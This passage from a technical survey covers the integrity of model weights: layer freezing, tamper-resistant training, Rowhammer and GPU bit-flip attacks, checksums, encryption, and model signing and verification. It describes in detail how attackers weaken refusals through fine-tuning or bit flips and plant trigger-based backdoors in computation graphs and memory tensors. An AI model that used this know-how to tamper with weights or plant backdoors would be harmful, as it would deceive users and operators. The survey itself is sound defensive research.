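Freezing did have some effect. A second model judged fewer of the answers unsafe, and the share that were safe without being recognisable refusals rose from 7 to 30 per cent. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the partly frozen Llama learned its task and still refused 74 to 92 per cent of dangerous requests. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent. A provider can reasonably freeze layers to protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few bad examples, but an attacker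 will get around this by supplying more.

Freezing the individual neurons most important to safety also did not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks, according to earlier work cited in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026).

### Training weights to resist tampering

Freezing works only if the defender controls the training run. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file and train all of it, so write permissions no longer protect the model. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make published weights hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In one such method, TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. Another, Representation Noising, removes the internal representations of harmful material that an attacker would build on.

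Lee and colleagues credit TAR with safeguards that survive hundreds of fine-tuning steps. This measures the effort an attack takes, but doesn't guarantee that the weights cannot change. The attacker can train a private copy for longer or try other training settings, and nobody can count the failed attempts. The simulated attacks cover only what the developer thought to try. Tamper resistance is most useful against people with little skill or computing time. An owner who only needs to know that the copy in service is unmodified can compare digests, which takes less work and is more certain.

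### Confining what training writes

Adapters separate new learning from old. A developer may also want to separate trusted from untrusted material during the original training run, or to keep dangerous knowledge in weights that can later be deleted. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing for these purposes in 2024. During training, the program computes a gradient for each weight, which is the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. Gradient routing masks these gradients differently depending on the training example. For instance, documents about virology might update only a reserved block of weights, while all other documents update only the rest. Deleting the block should then remove much of the model's knowledge of virology and little else.

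The mask is an access list inside the training program that specifies which documents can change which weights. Used to protect integrity, it would let untrusted web text change only the reserved block. This prevents web text from changing the trusted weights directly, but it can still influence them indirectly. If the block is active while the trusted weights train on trusted text, its output affects their gradients, and they can come to rely on whatever it has learned from the web.

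To close that route, the developer has to switch off the block whenever they train the trusted weights. If the two parts share no other training state, such as running averages, the trusted weights then end up exactly as they would have without the untrusted documents. The full model still uses the block when it answers, so this again protects the weights but not the model's behaviour.

This approach depends on correct labels. If the developer labels a virology document as general text, training on it updates the general weights. Igor Shilov and colleagues designed a 2025 variant, selective gradient masking, with such errors in mind. Labelling by origin is easier than labelling by topic, because the developer usually knows which site or supplier a document came from. But knowing the source doesn't establish who wrote the text, since a trusted site may carry comments from strangers.

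### Learning after release

Most language models stop changing their weights when they go into service. Some newer designs continue to learn, in one of three places.

| Design | What changes | What determines the change |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time memory | A small network inside the model, while the model reads | How badly the small network predicted the incoming text |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few entries in a large table of learned values | Which entries the new text uses much more than ordinary text does |
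| Self-generated updates | An adapter or the main weights | Training examples that the model writes for itself |

Test-time memory, as in the Titans design from Google researchers, uses a small network whose weights update as the model reads, with the largest updates for surprising text. Someone who writes a document for the model to read can make the text surprising on purpose. If the developer resets the network after each document, the effect lasts no longer than a prompt injection confined to one conversation; otherwise, the changes to the weights persist after the document ends.

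Sparse memory fine-tuning limits how many memory entries one text can change. Jessy Lin and colleagues developed it in 2025 to reduce forgetting, since changing fewer entries interferes less with what the model has already learned. The limit may narrow the damage from poisoned text, but it doesn't stop that text from changing the model. An attacker who wants to corrupt only a model's information about one company can write about that company, and the selection rule will pick the relevant entries.

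The origin of training data is harder to track when the model writes the data itself. In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, a model reads a passage, writes out its implications as training examples, and trains on them. If the passage is false, the examples restate the falsehood in several ways, all in the model's own words. A filter that treats the model's text as trusted would accept every one. The remedy is to give each generated example the trust level of the passage it came from.

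Evidence about attacks on these designs is indirect. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by directly rewriting a model's built-in memory component, leaving its other weights unchanged. Their result confirms that altered memory values can control a model's behaviour, but they did not feed the model poisoned text, so they did not test how much text a stranger would need to produce such values through ordinary learning. Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor takes a near-constant number of documents, but they studied ordinary training, and their finding may not carry over to systems that update a few entries at a time.

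### Removing the addition

The best argument for freezing the weights is that it makes damage reversible. If an adapter turns out to be poisoned, the owner can unload it and recover the original model exactly. Elastic weight consolidation and direct editing allow this only if the owner has kept a full copy of the earlier weights.

An operator can recover the original weights exactly only if the adapter is stored separately. Hu and colleagues note that an operator can merge *BA* into *W*₀ to make the model run faster, and later subtract it again. But because computers round the results, the subtraction may not restore *W*₀ exactly. In a common 16-bit format, adding 1 to a weight of 0.001 gives 1, and subtracting 1 then gives 0 instead of 0.001. The owner should merge only in a working copy and reload *W*₀ from its own file.

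Separate adapters also limit how much good learning is lost when bad learning is removed. Suppose a company trains an adapter for each supplier's data directly on the original model. If one supplier's data proves to be poisoned, the company can delete that adapter and keep the rest. If it had trained each adapter on top of the previous ones, the later adapters would have learned to work with the poisoned one, and the company would have to retrain them.

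Removing a whole adapter gives the same result however an attacker arranged the harmful change. Removing only the harmful part would keep the useful part, but this can fail. Lee and colleagues deleted the two strongest directions in the change that a harmful fine-tune had made, which restored refusal in four models after short attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about it defeated it by spreading the change over more directions.

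The owner still has to notice that something is wrong. A frozen original helps, because the owner can run a suspicious request with and without the adapter and compare the answers. If the adapter contains a backdoor, though, the answers will usually match until a request contains the trigger. Unloading the adapter also does not reverse a payment the model has already approved, or clean up the notes it wrote to a database while the adapter was active.

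## Bit flips in stored weights and run-time checks

Freezing the weights stops the training program from changing them. But a running model's weights are stored as electric charges in memory chips, and a hardware fault can change those charges even when no program has written to them. Access rules apply only when a program requests a write, so they do not cover these changes.

### Rowhammer and shared hardware

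Most computer memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny cell. The cells leak charge, so the memory has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can read some rows so often between refreshes that bits flip in neighbouring rows. In this attack, known as Rowhammer, the program only reads memory it is allowed to read. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but these can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly bypassed them.

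The attacker's data must be physically close to the victim's. This can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one GPU, the type of processor that runs most neural networks. Each customer's data may stay in the card's memory between turns, so one customer's rows can end up beside the rows that hold another customer's model weights. The software that separates customers controls which addresses each may use, but not electrical disturbance between memory cells.

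Rowhammer needs no special privileges, but attackers with more access have other options. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists compromised firmware, peripherals that write to memory directly, and interference with a processor's voltage or clock.

### The arithmetic of one flip

The damage depends on which bit flips. Half precision, a common format for weights, uses 16 bits: a sign *s*, a five-bit exponent *e* and a ten-bit fraction *m*. The value is

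(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary, and the fraction is zero.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

In float16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 changes the stored exponent from 01110 (14) to 11110 (30), so the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The same flip multiplies almost any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536, and the result dominates every sum it enters. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that has a longer exponent and is used by many language models, the flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

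Weights stored as 8-bit integers are safer because a bit flip cannot push them outside a fixed range. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 0.5, stored as 127. A weight stored as 3 is then about 0.012, and flipping its top bit gives −125, or about −0.49. This is a large change for one weight, but the new value is still smaller in magnitude than the layer's largest weight.

### Chosen flips and random flips

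In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) asked how many bit flips it takes to break an image classifier with 8-bit weights. Their program searched for the flip that would most increase the model's error, made that flip in a simulation, and repeated the process. In ResNet-18, which has about 93 million weight bits, 13 flips reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. A hundred random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

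Most random flips hit a low-order bit or a weight with little effect on the output, and their small errors partly cancel. An attacker who searches for flips can choose ones that all push the output in a harmful direction, and can exploit the way errors grow as they pass through a network. When Rakin and colleagues allowed flips only in the first layer of another classifier, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, whereas 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85 per cent. They cautioned that this pattern does not hold for every design, since the harmful flips in ResNets were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

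Galil and colleagues also found that in many image models, up to 100,000 random sign-bit flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but flipping two chosen sign bits reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8 per cent. They chose the bits mainly by looking for large weights in early layers, and did not need to run the model.

Random flips can be harmful, however. In 16-bit floating-point weights, about 6% of random flips would hit the highest exponent bit. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping this bit in one randomly chosen weight was enough to break a 32-bit version of ResNet-18.

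In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight bits that they could flip in the four banks (sections of memory) they tested. They then used four of these bits to attack five ImageNet classifiers running in half precision, moving the model's data between attempts so that the flip hit a different weight each time. Two of the bits flipped a weight's highest exponent bit. In the worst of 50 attempts, each of these reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and eight attempts were usually enough. The other two flipped fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

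The attack required that error correction be off and that the memory manager let the attacker influence where the victim's data was stored. The team found no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

### Language models

Language models are also vulnerable, although they have far more weights than these classifiers. Galil and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78 per cent to zero by flipping the signs of two weights. This model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and the two weights were in different sub-networks.

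A weight of 32,768 is easy to spot, so a defender might check that every weight stays within its layer's normal range. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) looked for flips that would pass such a check. They tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, stored in bfloat16. The models scored between 53 and 77 per cent on a multiple-choice test, and one chosen flip in each model reduced its score to zero. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. These results are the best of three searches, measured on 100 questions, and the flips were simulated.

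Attackers do not always find such a damaging bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped the top 64 bits from each of five selection methods, one bit at a time. Most of the methods were designed to flip several bits together. With the models stored as 8-bit integers, 120 of the 320 flips on Mistral 7B reduced its accuracy by at least half, compared with only 3 of 320 on Gemma 2 2B.

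Flipping any one of the 64 bit positions that one method found in Llama 2 cut accuracy by at least half in three image-and-text models built on Llama 2. An attacker can therefore find damaging bits by searching the public model, without ever seeing the weights of the model in service.

Other attacks have less obvious effects than a collapse. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes one that makes models generate text without stopping, which wastes the owner's computing power. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier method, SilentStriker, that makes answers wrong but keeps them fluent. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) used real Rowhammer flips on an A6000 GPU to weaken the refusal training of five language models.

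| Experiment | What the attacker knows | Access to the machine | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | All the weights and some sample inputs | Can flip chosen bits | Simulated |
| Galil and colleagues | The weights, but no data | Can write to the stored weights | Simulated |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | Which memory cells are weak | Runs an ordinary program on the same GPU, with error correction off | Real |
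| Guo and colleagues | All the weights and some sample inputs | Can flip one chosen bit | Simulated |
| Wang and colleagues | The public model that the target was built on | Can flip one chosen bit | Simulated |
| Coalson and colleagues | All the weights, though some flips carry over to related models | Runs an ordinary program on the same GPU, with error correction off | Real |

The simulations assume that the attacker can flip any bit the search selects. On a real card, only some memory cells are weak enough to flip, so the attacker must also get the selected bit into one of those cells. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. *Invisible Hands* (2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the model's publicly documented architecture and has no access to its weights, gradients or data.

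### The gap between check and use

A server can verify the signature on a model file when it loads the file, but that check cannot detect later changes to the copy in memory. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

The same gap occurs briefly during loading if a program verifies a file and then reopens it to read the weights, because an attacker can swap the file in between. The loader should instead read the file once into memory that other programs cannot write to, and compute the digest from that copy.

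The longer gap in protection begins after loading, because a model may stay in memory for weeks. If a bit flips in memory during that time, the file on disk still passes verification while the service answers requests with the altered copy. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, reviewed the protections of five machine-learning services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and concluded that these protections mainly cover the period before deployment and the first verification. Reloading the file removes any flips, but the owner has to know when to reload, and the attacker can flip bits again afterwards.

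### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory checks data each time the processor reads it. Researchers believe that cards like the A6000 store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in each such group, and it can detect two but not repair them. Three or more flips can look like a single flip of a different bit, in which case the hardware "corrects" the wrong bit and raises no alarm.

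Lin and colleagues found in *GPUHammer* that error correction on the A6000 takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. This overhead is modest, and error correction would have stopped their attack, because each weak bit was in a row of its own. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, described a much stronger attack. With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first study. There were so many flips that some fell close together. In four banks on each card, the team found 387 groups with two flips, which the hardware could detect but not repair, and 2 groups with three.

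They then turned on error correction for the A6000 and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each such error stops every program on the card and forces a reset, so an attacker can at least keep interrupting the service. Programs can also use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects the error, until it shuts down. The team exploited both this delay and an undetected triple error to take control of the host computer, assuming the attacker had sole use of the card. They corrupted the tables that map the card's memory rather than a model's weights, but an attacker who controls the host can change the weights too.

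Owners of these cards should still turn error correction on, since it repairs most flips and turns most of the rest into visible crashes, but it is no longer enough on its own. An administrator can watch the count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The attack did not work on the newer cards the team tested, or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs.

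Another option is to keep other customers out of the memory that holds the weights. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential computing mode reserves whole cards for one customer. Attacks between customers require the attacker's data to sit next to the victim's in memory, which either feature prevents, but the owner may pay for unused capacity.

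### Checksums over groups of weights

A program can also check the weights itself. When it loads the model, it divides the weights into groups and stores a checksum (a short value computed from the weights) for each group. While the model runs, the program recomputes the checksums and reloads any group whose checksum has changed. Lin and colleagues mention this defence in *GPUHammer* but do not measure its cost.

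A model with 8 billion half-precision weights takes up 16 gigabytes. A four-byte checksum for every 512 weights adds 62.5 megabytes, or 0.4 per cent.

The main drawback of these checks is the time they take, because each one has to read all the weights. A card that reads 800 gigabytes a second needs at least 20 milliseconds to read 16 gigabytes of weights. That delay is negligible if the check runs once a minute, but a server that answers 50 requests a second could send 3,000 answers from altered weights before the next check. Checking before every token would roughly double the memory traffic when the model is writing for one user. A compromise is to check once a minute but hold back payments and other serious actions until the next check passes.

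A checksum that is a plain sum will miss two bit flips if one adds 64 to a weight and the other subtracts 64, because the changes cancel out. A cryptographic digest would detect them but takes longer to compute. The reference values and the checking program are part of the trusted base, so they should not be in memory that the attacker can disturb.

Galil and colleagues propose saving effort by protecting only the most vulnerable sign bits. This works against an attacker who looks for the same bits, but fails if the attacker finds damaging bits that were left unprotected. Galil and colleagues also found that exponent flips damage language models even more than sign flips do, and Guo and colleagues found 53 bits in one small Qwen model that could each push its score below chance. Rakin and colleagues tried training a network to tolerate flips, but this did not work. They concluded that with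 93 million bits for an attacker to choose from, some would always remain vulnerable.

### Encryption without integrity

*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) shows why encrypting the weights in memory does not solve the problem, even though an attacker cannot read what they are changing. Tessera is a design for phones and other small devices in which the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. Naskar demonstrated the danger on one such device by reading out every weight of three models with only administrator rights. In Tessera, the weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and a circuit decrypts them in 64-byte pieces on their way into the accelerator.

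The circuit uses AES in counter mode, which generates a stream of secret bits *k* and combines it with the weights *w* by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips a bit of *w* wherever *k* has a 1. Memory therefore holds *w* ⊕ *k*. If an attacker flips some bits *f* in memory, the circuit decrypts the result to

(*w* ⊕ *k* ⊕ *f*) ⊕ *k* = *w* ⊕ *f*

When weights are encrypted by XORing them with a keystream, flipping bits in the ciphertext flips the same bits in the decrypted weights. An attacker who knows where a half-precision 0.5 is stored can therefore turn it into 32,768 without knowing the key. Other encryption modes scramble a whole block when one bit of it changes. The attacker can't control the result, but the block still decrypts to random weights.

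Tessera keeps weights secret but does not detect changes to them, a distinction between secrecy and integrity that Biba drew in the 1970s. Naskar calls the lack of an integrity check "a security-critical gap" and the most important thing to fix before anyone builds the design. Tessera's projected overhead, 1.6 per cent of memory bandwidth, covers only the encryption.

The remedy is authenticated encryption, which adds a tag to each piece of data. The circuit computes the tag with a secret key and checks it before releasing the data, so an attacker without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered weights. A 16-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 25 per cent to the storage. Larger pieces reduce this overhead, but the circuit must then fetch more data before it can use any.

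Naskar also suggests a hash tree over the tags, with its root in a secure part of the chip. The tree matters if the weights change in service, because an attacker could otherwise put back an old piece of the weights with its old, valid tag. If the weights never change under a given key and each tag also covers the piece's address, only one version of each piece is valid, and the tags alone are enough.

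A hash tree can require fetching a lot of extra data if the pieces are small. The 16-gigabyte model has 250 million pieces of 64 bytes, so its tree has 28 levels. Checking one piece from the root can mean fetching 28 digests of 32 bytes each, fourteen times as much data as the piece itself. With blocks of one megabyte, there are only 16,000 digests, which take up half a megabyte and could stay on the chip. The chip must also keep each verified block in its own memory until it has used it, because a bit may flip in the DRAM copy after the check. Naskar leaves the design and timing of his version to future work.

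### Checks from outside the device

The buyer of a licensed model may have no access to its weights and no reason to trust the seller's checks. Paul and Zuzak's Michscan instead measures the device's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers the device processes. Before deployment, the buyer records the power consumption of a device known to be sound. Later, the buyer records the deployed device's power consumption and tests statistically whether the two recordings differ by more than noise would explain.

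Tests on a small microcontroller covered four models and three kinds of tampering: backdoors, retraining on bad data and injected faults. In 1,600 test cases, the method detected every altered model from five runs and raised no false alarms. Even an attacker who controls all the device's software cannot switch off the measurement. But the method needs a trustworthy first recording and physical access to the power supply, which cloud customers do not have. The test device also ran only one program at a time, so the results may not apply to a GPU that serves many users.

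Cloud customers can at least send the same test questions at intervals and compare the answers. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a customer who tracks only accuracy could easily miss some bit flips. At least 14 of the 64 flips that one method chose for Llama 2 reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth, yet made it give the same answer to more than half of the questions.

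## Signing and verifying model files

Checks on weights in memory rely on the file having held the right weights when the owner loaded it. Most organisations load models that someone else trained. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing them. A file may pass through a hub, a mirror site and a conversion tool before anyone runs it, and whoever controls one of these can replace the file.

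### Files that run code

For years, most models made with the PyTorch library came as pickle files, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and one of these instructions can call any function the file names. An attacker can name the function that runs system commands. Loading the file then runs the attacker's commands with all the permissions of the loading program, even if nobody uses the model.

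Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, number format, shape and position of each tensor (an array of weights), and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader only copies numbers, so a file cannot make it call a function.

PyTorch kept pickle but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loader by default rejects files that contain anything beyond weights and a few simple types. The restricted mode was previously optional, and version 2.6 also fixed a flaw that let attackers run code despite the restriction. Filtering pickle files is less safe than using a format that cannot contain executable code.

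Safetensors protects the computer that loads the file, but it does not detect bad weights. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It edited one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. On a standard benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 per cent. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. Neither a malware scan nor an ordinary quality test would have revealed the edit to a user who misread the name.

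### Signing step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it. With the public signing service Sigstore, the procedure is:

1. The signing program computes a digest of every file in the model's folder.
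2. It writes the file names and digests into a list, the manifest.
3. The developer, or the training job itself, proves its identity by logging in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity.
4. The program signs the manifest with the key and records the signature and certificate in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the manifest.

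A manifest for a small language model might look like this:

```
config.json                    digest 1
tokenizer.json                 digest 2
chat_template.jinja            digest 3
weights-1-of-2.safetensors     digest 4
weights-2-of-2.safetensors     digest 5
-------------------------------------------
one signature over the whole list
```

The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file also contains the manifest and what the recipient needs to verify the signature, such as the certificate and log entry details. Publishers who don't want to use Sigstore can sign with their own long-lived key or a company certificate.

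Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The log entry shows that the signing happened within that time, so the signature can still be verified years later. The developer has no long-lived key for an attacker to steal, but an attacker who takes over the developer's account or the training job can still obtain a certificate.

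Sigstore also presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. Insider attacks do happen, and *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance. But the log only makes signatures visible, so someone at the company has to watch it for entries that nobody authorised.

The recipient also has to know whose signature to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT under its own identity, and a tool that accepts any valid signature would have accepted it. The verification command for a Sigstore signature therefore requires the user to specify the expected identity and the service that authenticates it.

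Signing removes the need to trust the hub that stores the files. After a break-in at a hub, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone with a signed manifest from before the break-in can check whether a model file has changed without relying on the hub's investigation.

### Adoption

Publishers have adopted signing faster than users have adopted verification. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue as part of the publishing process. OpenSSF reports a prototype for Google's hub Kaggle that signs models automatically when authors upload them. Automatic signing lets users detect changes made after the upload, but if an attacker has hijacked the author's account, the hub will sign the attacker's file.

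A signature on a model file protects only those who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcement "remains manual" in the systems that download models onto servers. The closest thing it found to an automatic check is an add-on that verifies the model before a job starts, but only if an operator has labelled the job. An unlabelled job loads whatever it downloads, so the add-on does not meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor must always be invoked.

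### The cost for large files

A program has to read the whole file to compute a digest, and the usual method works through it in order on one processor core. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. At four bytes per weight, the model is 6.4 gigabytes, so a 100-gigabyte file would take nearly seven minutes at the same speed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly estimates several minutes for 100 gigabytes and more than ten for a model approaching a terabyte.

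An owner who loads a model once a month will hardly notice this, but it matters to a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises, or to a company that deploys dozens of variants a day. Their operators may be tempted to skip the check.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, moves the work to the GPU. It divides the model into blocks, computes their digests in parallel, and combines them in one of two ways. One is a hash tree. The other, a lattice hash, adds the block digests together:

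*H* = *h*(1, block 1) + *h*(2, block 2) + … + *h*(*n*, block *n*)

Each digest is a long row of numbers, and the sums wrap around at a fixed limit. Addition ignores order, so each digest includes its block's position to prevent an attacker from rearranging the blocks unnoticed. If fine-tuning changes only block 2, the program subtracts that block's old digest from the sum and adds the new one, without recomputing the others.

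Sentry was up to 269 times faster than a processor-based method for models and up to 180 times faster for data sets. If the 269-fold speedup held for a 100-gigabyte file, checking it would take about a second and a half instead of seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara put the speed of the link between main memory and the GPU at 32 gigabytes a second, so moving the file would take longer than checking it.

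Sentry also checks the copy that the GPU will use, so an attacker cannot swap the file after a check elsewhere. It assumes that the user's machine can be trusted, and it cannot detect bits that flip after the check.

### Hardware attestation

A customer who rents a model in the cloud has to trust the operator's claim that the check took place. Hardware attestation could replace that claim with a statement signed by the machine. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel build on the company's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which runs a virtual machine that the cloud operator's software cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a description of what is running inside. If the verification program runs in that virtual machine, the customer can confirm remotely that the right program checked the right model.

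TDX by itself protects the main processor, but the model runs on the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara plan to use an extension, TDX Connect, to bring the GPU inside the same protected boundary. In 2025, only the faster hashing and the link to PyTorch were available, and they listed hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. They claim their method cuts the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

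Attestation adds the hardware maker, its firmware and the GPU to the trusted base. It also doesn't detect mistakes in the program it attests. For example, the sample loader in Spoczynski and Melara's paper checks the model file and then reopens it to load the weights. This leaves the gap between check and use that they set out to close.

### What the manifest has to cover

A model's behaviour depends on its computation graph as well as its weights. The graph specifies which operations the program applies to the weights and in what order. Formats such as ONNX, which developers use to move models between programs, store this graph as data that anyone can edit.

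Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, planted a backdoor there. They ran 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts through a model and used the average difference between its internal states on the two sets to obtain a vector that suppresses refusals. They then added operations to the graph to look for a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears, these operations delete it from the input, use the vector to alter the model's internal state at many layers, and leave a marker in the model's working memory so that the effect continues. They disguised the test for the trigger as a matrix multiplication, a common step in neural networks.

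Neither of the two models that Schulz and colleagues attacked complied with any of the harmful test requests before the change. Afterwards, with the trigger, Phi-3 mini complied with 62 per cent of them and Llama 3.2 3B with 70 per cent. Answers took about 1.2 per cent longer. The trained weights did not change, so a digest of the weights alone would still have matched. Schulz and colleagues recommend signing the full graph.

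Attackers can also tamper with a model's chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the user's message and the standing instructions into the text the model reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, because they expect to keep editing templates and settings. The paper's attack operated in the unsigned part. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it whenever the model runs would prevent the attack, but every edit to a template would then require a new signature.

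Checking most of the weights is not enough either. The built-in memory that Fogel and colleagues attacked in BadEngram consists of a large table of learned values, which the model looks up by short sequences of words, and a few tensors called the fusion parameters. These parameters transform each retrieved value and control how strongly it affects the rest of the network.

They first tried the attack on a small model with 14.2 million weights that sorts inputs into five classes. With the table frozen, changing the fusion parameters made the attack succeed on 90.3 per cent of inputs with the trigger. Changing 72 rows of the table as well raised this to 96.6 per cent. Restoring the original values at retrieval cut the rate to 0.15 per cent, which confirms that the backdoor worked through the memory.

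The larger test used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, released in August 2026. Fogel and colleagues left its memory table of 51 billion weights unchanged and retrained six fusion tensors, which hold 0.019 per cent of the model. The trigger was the string "ZQV-7192". The results table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to requests from two public test sets. Every request was wrapped in text designed to get past refusals.

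| Test set | Model | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | Original | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| HarmBench (115 requests) | Backdoored | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | Original | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | Backdoored | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The team trained a separate backdoored copy for each test set. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench copy scored 84 per cent and the original scored 87, a gap too small for most users to notice.

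They also wrote a verifier that checks every part of the model against a signed manifest before loading and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or altered. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the backdoored one, identifying exactly the six changed tensors. A verifier that covered only the memory table or only the main network would have missed the attack.

Some designs distribute the memory table separately, so that owners can update it often or keep it in cheaper storage. The manifest must then specify which version of the main network the table belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could pair an old table with a new network, and both signatures would still verify.

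Checking a random sample of the file saves little. Suppose an owner divides the Qwen model into 176,000 blocks of a million weights each, of which the six tensors fill about 33. The owner has to check about 9 per cent of the file to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one altered block. If the attacker confines the change to one block, the owner has to check 95 per cent of the file for the same chance.

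### Converted copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the files the developer signed. In a quantized copy, a third party has rounded the weights to about four bits each to save memory. The rounding changes every digest, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The converter can sign the copy, but that signature only shows who made it, not whether they added a backdoor.

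The remedy is to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare digests, much as volunteers rebuild Debian's software packages from source code. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained weights recorded everything needed to reproduce its file exactly, partly because the format has no field for the software environment.

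The environment matters because it can affect rounding. Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. This difference can change the scale that the converter chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the four-bit files. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on ordinary PC processors. They also found that one compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested, with a negligible loss of quality (perplexity rose by 0.06 per cent). The problem therefore looks fixable, mostly by changing a default and recording a few settings.

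Without an exact match, a verifier would have to judge whether the differences are innocent. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random changes to up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights stayed within the normal variation between machines, and their statistics failed to detect a targeted edit. Exact rebuilding can also miss an attack. An attacker can prepare an original model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone rounds its weights. An honest conversion then produces the harmful copy, and every digest matches.

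### Backdoors that no test can find

A signature proves who vouched for a file but doesn't prove that the file is safe. Google (2025) argues that if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing guarantees that users can trust the model, but this holds only if the training data was also sound.

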